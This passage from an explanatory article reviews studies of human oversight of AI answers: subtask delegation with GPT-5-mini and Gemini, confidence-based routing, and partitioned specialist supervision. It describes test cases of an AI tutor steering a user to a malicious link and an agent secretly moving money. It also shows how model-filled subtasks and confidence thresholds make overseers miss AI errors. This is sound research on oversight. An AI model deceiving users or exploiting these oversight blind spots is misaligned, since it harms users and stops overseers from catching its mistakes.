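| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 28% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50% | 8% |
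| Is this AI tutor manipulating the user? (Hidden Agenda) | 57% | 0% |
| Is this AI agent sabotaging its task? (SHADE-Arena) | 17% | 0% |
| Is this AI assistant lying? (Web of Lies) | 100% | 0% |

Searches for facts are easy to divide. To find a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events, for example, people can look up each event separately. The gain on story comprehension is harder to credit to people, because GPT-5-mini sent them almost none of the subtasks and the final answers were exactly as accurate as GPT-5-mini's own.

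In the deception tests, people read a conversation and judged whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one conversation, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the task of judging this conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments, and answered them all itself with high confidence. None of the subtasks in either case addressed whether the assistant was doing something suspicious, so even careful work on them could not have led to the right answer.

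Confidence also predicted poorly where people could help. When GPT-5-mini got one deception question right and another wrong, it was more confident in the right answer only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The 0.8 threshold therefore kept people away from questions where they were needed.

Dividing tasks failed on the science questions for another reason. Many of these questions required people to consider several expert-level constraints at once. On some, GPT-5-mini confidently answered every subtask but got some of them wrong, and the process had no step at which anyone could discover the mistake.

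These percentages come from very few questions. The improvement on Humanity's Last Exam is two more right answers, and the science result is one right answer out of 12. Xu and colleagues say in their introduction that delegation improved people's accuracy on the questions where the model was unsure, but their figures for individual participants imply a small fall, from 28.4 to about 26 percent. They also contradict themselves about whether participants saw GPT-5-mini's answers to the subtasks. They say in their description of the method that participants did, but in their analysis they say participants didn't and use this to explain why participants showed no sign of relying too much on the model. That explanation is hard to accept until they resolve the contradiction.

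### A larger test of the same idea

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* followed in October 2026 with a revised method and far more data. Its 3,957 questions came from eight datasets, and 416 crowd workers made 35,613 judgements in July and August. For every question, three people answered unaided, three chose with the help of three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three used iterative subtask delegation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each group of three was treated as a committee, and its most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

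In iterative subtask delegation, Gemini first states the overall objective and then divides the question into subtasks. It has to explain why each subtask matters to the objective, so that the real question doesn't get lost again. It answers each subtask several times, and its confidence is the share of those answers that agree. Where confidence is high, the person sees Gemini's answer filled in and can edit it. The person answers the remaining subtasks. Gemini then either divides the unresolved subtasks further or drafts a final answer for the person to review.

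Committee accuracy was 62.5 percent unaided and 64.5 percent with delegation. But on the questions Gemini got wrong when working alone, committee accuracy fell from 36.2 percent unaided to 21.8 percent with delegation. The study's figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 questions.

| Right answers from committees | Where Gemini was right (634 questions) | Where Gemini was wrong (366 questions) | All 1,000 |
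|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| With delegation | 565 | 80 | 645 |

Delegation added 72 right answers on questions that Gemini could already answer, but lost 52 on the 366 questions where a person could have corrected it. This is a small improvement for someone who uses only the people's answers, but a loss for oversight, because a developer who already has Gemini's answers needs people mainly for those 366 questions.

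One measure of what people can add to the model is the score of a perfect referee, who picks the right answer whenever either the committee or Gemini has it. With unaided committees, the referee would get 634 + 132 = 766 questions right, or 76.6 percent. With delegation, the total falls to 634 + 80 = 714, so delegation reduced what people could add.

The averages again hide large differences between subjects. These are the results on the questions that the researchers held back for testing.

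| What people had to judge | Unaided | With delegation | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| When fair treatment of groups means different treatment (Diff-Aware) | 38% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an AI agent's behaviour is suspicious (SHADE-Arena) | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 40% | 48% | 47% |
| Facts about different cultures (CulturalBench) | 71% | 73% | 67% |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive (Liar's Bench) | 47% | 48% | 43% |
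| Whether a household robot should refuse a task (SafeAgentBench) | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Which of two replies a user preferred (Attune) | 46% | 45% | 49% |
| Facts that people can look up (FACTS) | 80% | 77% | 89% |

On the two deception tests, accuracy didn't fall to zero as it had in the earlier study. Asking the model to connect each subtask to the objective may have helped, but the researchers also changed the model and used all kinds of questions instead of only those where the model was unsure. In the three cases with the largest gains, people became about as accurate as Gemini. That is useful if Gemini is right, but a developer could have got the same accuracy by using Gemini alone.

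### Why people corrected fewer mistakes

Gemini had usually filled in the subtasks before a person saw them. On CulturalBench, it filled in 96 percent of them and left none blank in 86.5 percent of sessions. People were supposed to contribute where the model was uncertain, but they mostly reviewed its answers.

Those answers came from the same model whose mistakes the people were meant to catch. If Gemini misreads a question, it is likely to divide the question according to the same misreading. Its measure of confidence doesn't detect this, because it can't distinguish a mistake that Gemini makes every time from a correct answer. Majority voting among copies of a model has the same weakness.

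In one example, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art, and people had to guess which of two replies the user preferred. One reply discussed the specific worry, while the other began with generic reassurance. All three unaided people correctly picked the specific reply. In the delegation condition, Gemini had already filled in that the generic reply was more empathetic and better overall, and all three people chose it. The subtasks looked like careful deliberation, but they repeated Gemini's original preference. One subtask also established that the two replies shared the same middle and closing text, which might have counted against that preference, but the final answer did not account for this. People in the delegation condition also spent longer on the question than those who worked alone.

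Dividing a task can also lose an answer that the model already has. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a film producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was right, but people saw only its subtasks. The three attempts each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each ended with a different wrong director. In one of them, the right name appeared, but later steps included arguments against it.

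People who saw three complete candidate answers did about as badly as those who saw subtasks. On the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent, even though the questions hadn't been divided. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on Liar's Bench and 16 percent on Attune. Showing people a model's conclusions therefore seems to cause much of the drop in accuracy, whether or not the task is divided. The study didn't include a condition in which people saw the same subtasks with every answer blank, so we can't tell how much the division itself contributed.

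Similarly, an earlier fact-checking study led by Jain found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. The October researchers suggest testing this on questions where a model is confidently wrong and asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice.

On detailed plans for household robots that were unsafe, unaided committees were right 89.7 percent of the time, and committees with delegation were right 84.9 percent of the time. Committees with delegation were more accurate on safe plans, so the average alone would not show that people had become more willing to approve dangerous ones.

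### How far to trust the comparison

These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On the household-robot questions, for example, 11 people gave all the unaided answers and 43 gave those with delegation. If those 11 were unusually careful, the aided group would look worse for reasons unrelated to the method.

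A processing error also nearly distorted the results on CulturalBench. The software initially discarded 25.8 percent of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded almost none of those with delegation. This produced most of delegation's apparent advantage on that dataset until the researchers corrected it. Since an error of this kind can easily be larger than two percentage points, the overall gain from 62.5 to 64.5 percent is weak evidence that delegation helps. The drop of more than 14 points on Gemini's errors is harder to explain by chance or by who took part, because it is much larger and a similar drop appeared with the other kind of assistance and another model.

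Xu and colleagues didn't find this drop. On questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, their participants were right 19.3 percent of the time alone and 20.5 percent with delegation. But they had chosen questions that were hard for the model and usually hard for people too, so accuracy had little room to fall. Their participants performed about as badly without help as the October participants did with it.

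Both studies used crowd workers instead of experts. An expert might be quicker to reject a wrong answer that a model has filled in, though neither study tested this. The October study, which had a senior author at the UK AI Security Institute, Konstantinos Voudouris, started from the premise that AI oversight ultimately depends on human judgement, which is quickly becoming its weakest part. Both studies support this concern, but unaided people still got many things right that the models got wrong. People's mistakes overlapped less with either model's than the two models' mistakes overlapped with each other.

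### Choosing whom to believe

There is no perfect way to choose between the committee's answer and the model's, so the researchers tested software that makes the choice for each question, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always using whichever source was better on that dataset.

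The missed corrections were concentrated in the datasets where safety matters most. On the household-robot questions and the two deception tests, a rule based on confidence and two versions of a rule based on the question's content all missed the same 59 percent or so of the available human corrections, compared with 3 or 4 percent on the other five datasets. Models can all agree on a wrong answer about whether an action is safe, and a rule based on confidence will then never send the question to a person.

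Delegation made this problem slightly worse, because it also raised people's confidence. The software therefore chose their answers more often, and the combined system was 0.5 points less accurate than one using unaided people, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues had hoped to choose by the subject of the question instead. They had noticed, for example, that people were better at spotting social manipulation and the AI at spotting suspicious links. When the October researchers gave a language model rules based on these patterns, its choices did no better on average than always using the AI's answer.

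### Dividing the experts instead of the task

Some tasks can't be split into parts that make sense on their own, as the science questions showed. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes leaving such a task whole and dividing the possible answers among specialists. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient can often still rule out heart disease, so the method doesn't require any single doctor to be able to make the diagnosis.

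Suppose each question has several possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the right answer. If the specialist says no, the researchers have ruled out only one answer, but they can still use that information to estimate how accurate an AI system is.

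Let *A* be the system's true accuracy. When the system is right, it never gives the answer that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist has ruled out one of these at random, so it avoids the ruled-out answer with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). The share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer is therefore

*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1)

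Solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If each question has four possible answers, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90 percent of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent, and people can calculate this without knowing the right answer to any question.

The price is that each judgement carries less information. To be as precise as *n* questions with known answers, the estimate needs

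*n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*)

questions with one answer ruled out. For four options and an accuracy of 70 percent, this is nearly four times as many, and for ten options more than 12 times. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine the two kinds of question, giving more weight to whichever estimate is more precise. They tried the method on standard tests for language models and on questions from finance and medicine. They also used the estimate to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and report that the agents improved.

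The method depends on specialists being right about their own fields. If two in every 100 answers they ruled out were correct, a system with a true accuracy of 70 percent would appear to score about 66 percent. Somebody also has to list the possible answers in advance and match each one to a field. This is feasible for a diagnosis, but much harder for a transit plan or a long computer program, where a flaw may arise from how two fields interact.

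The estimate also describes a system's average performance, so a doctor can't tell from it whether to follow the system's advice about a particular patient. A specialist's "no" shows that the system is wrong about that patient only if the system chose the answer in that specialist's field. With four options, a randomly chosen specialist has the right field one time in four. But the specialist sees the whole case and can judge it without seeing the AI system's answer. People in the delegation experiments rarely had that independence.
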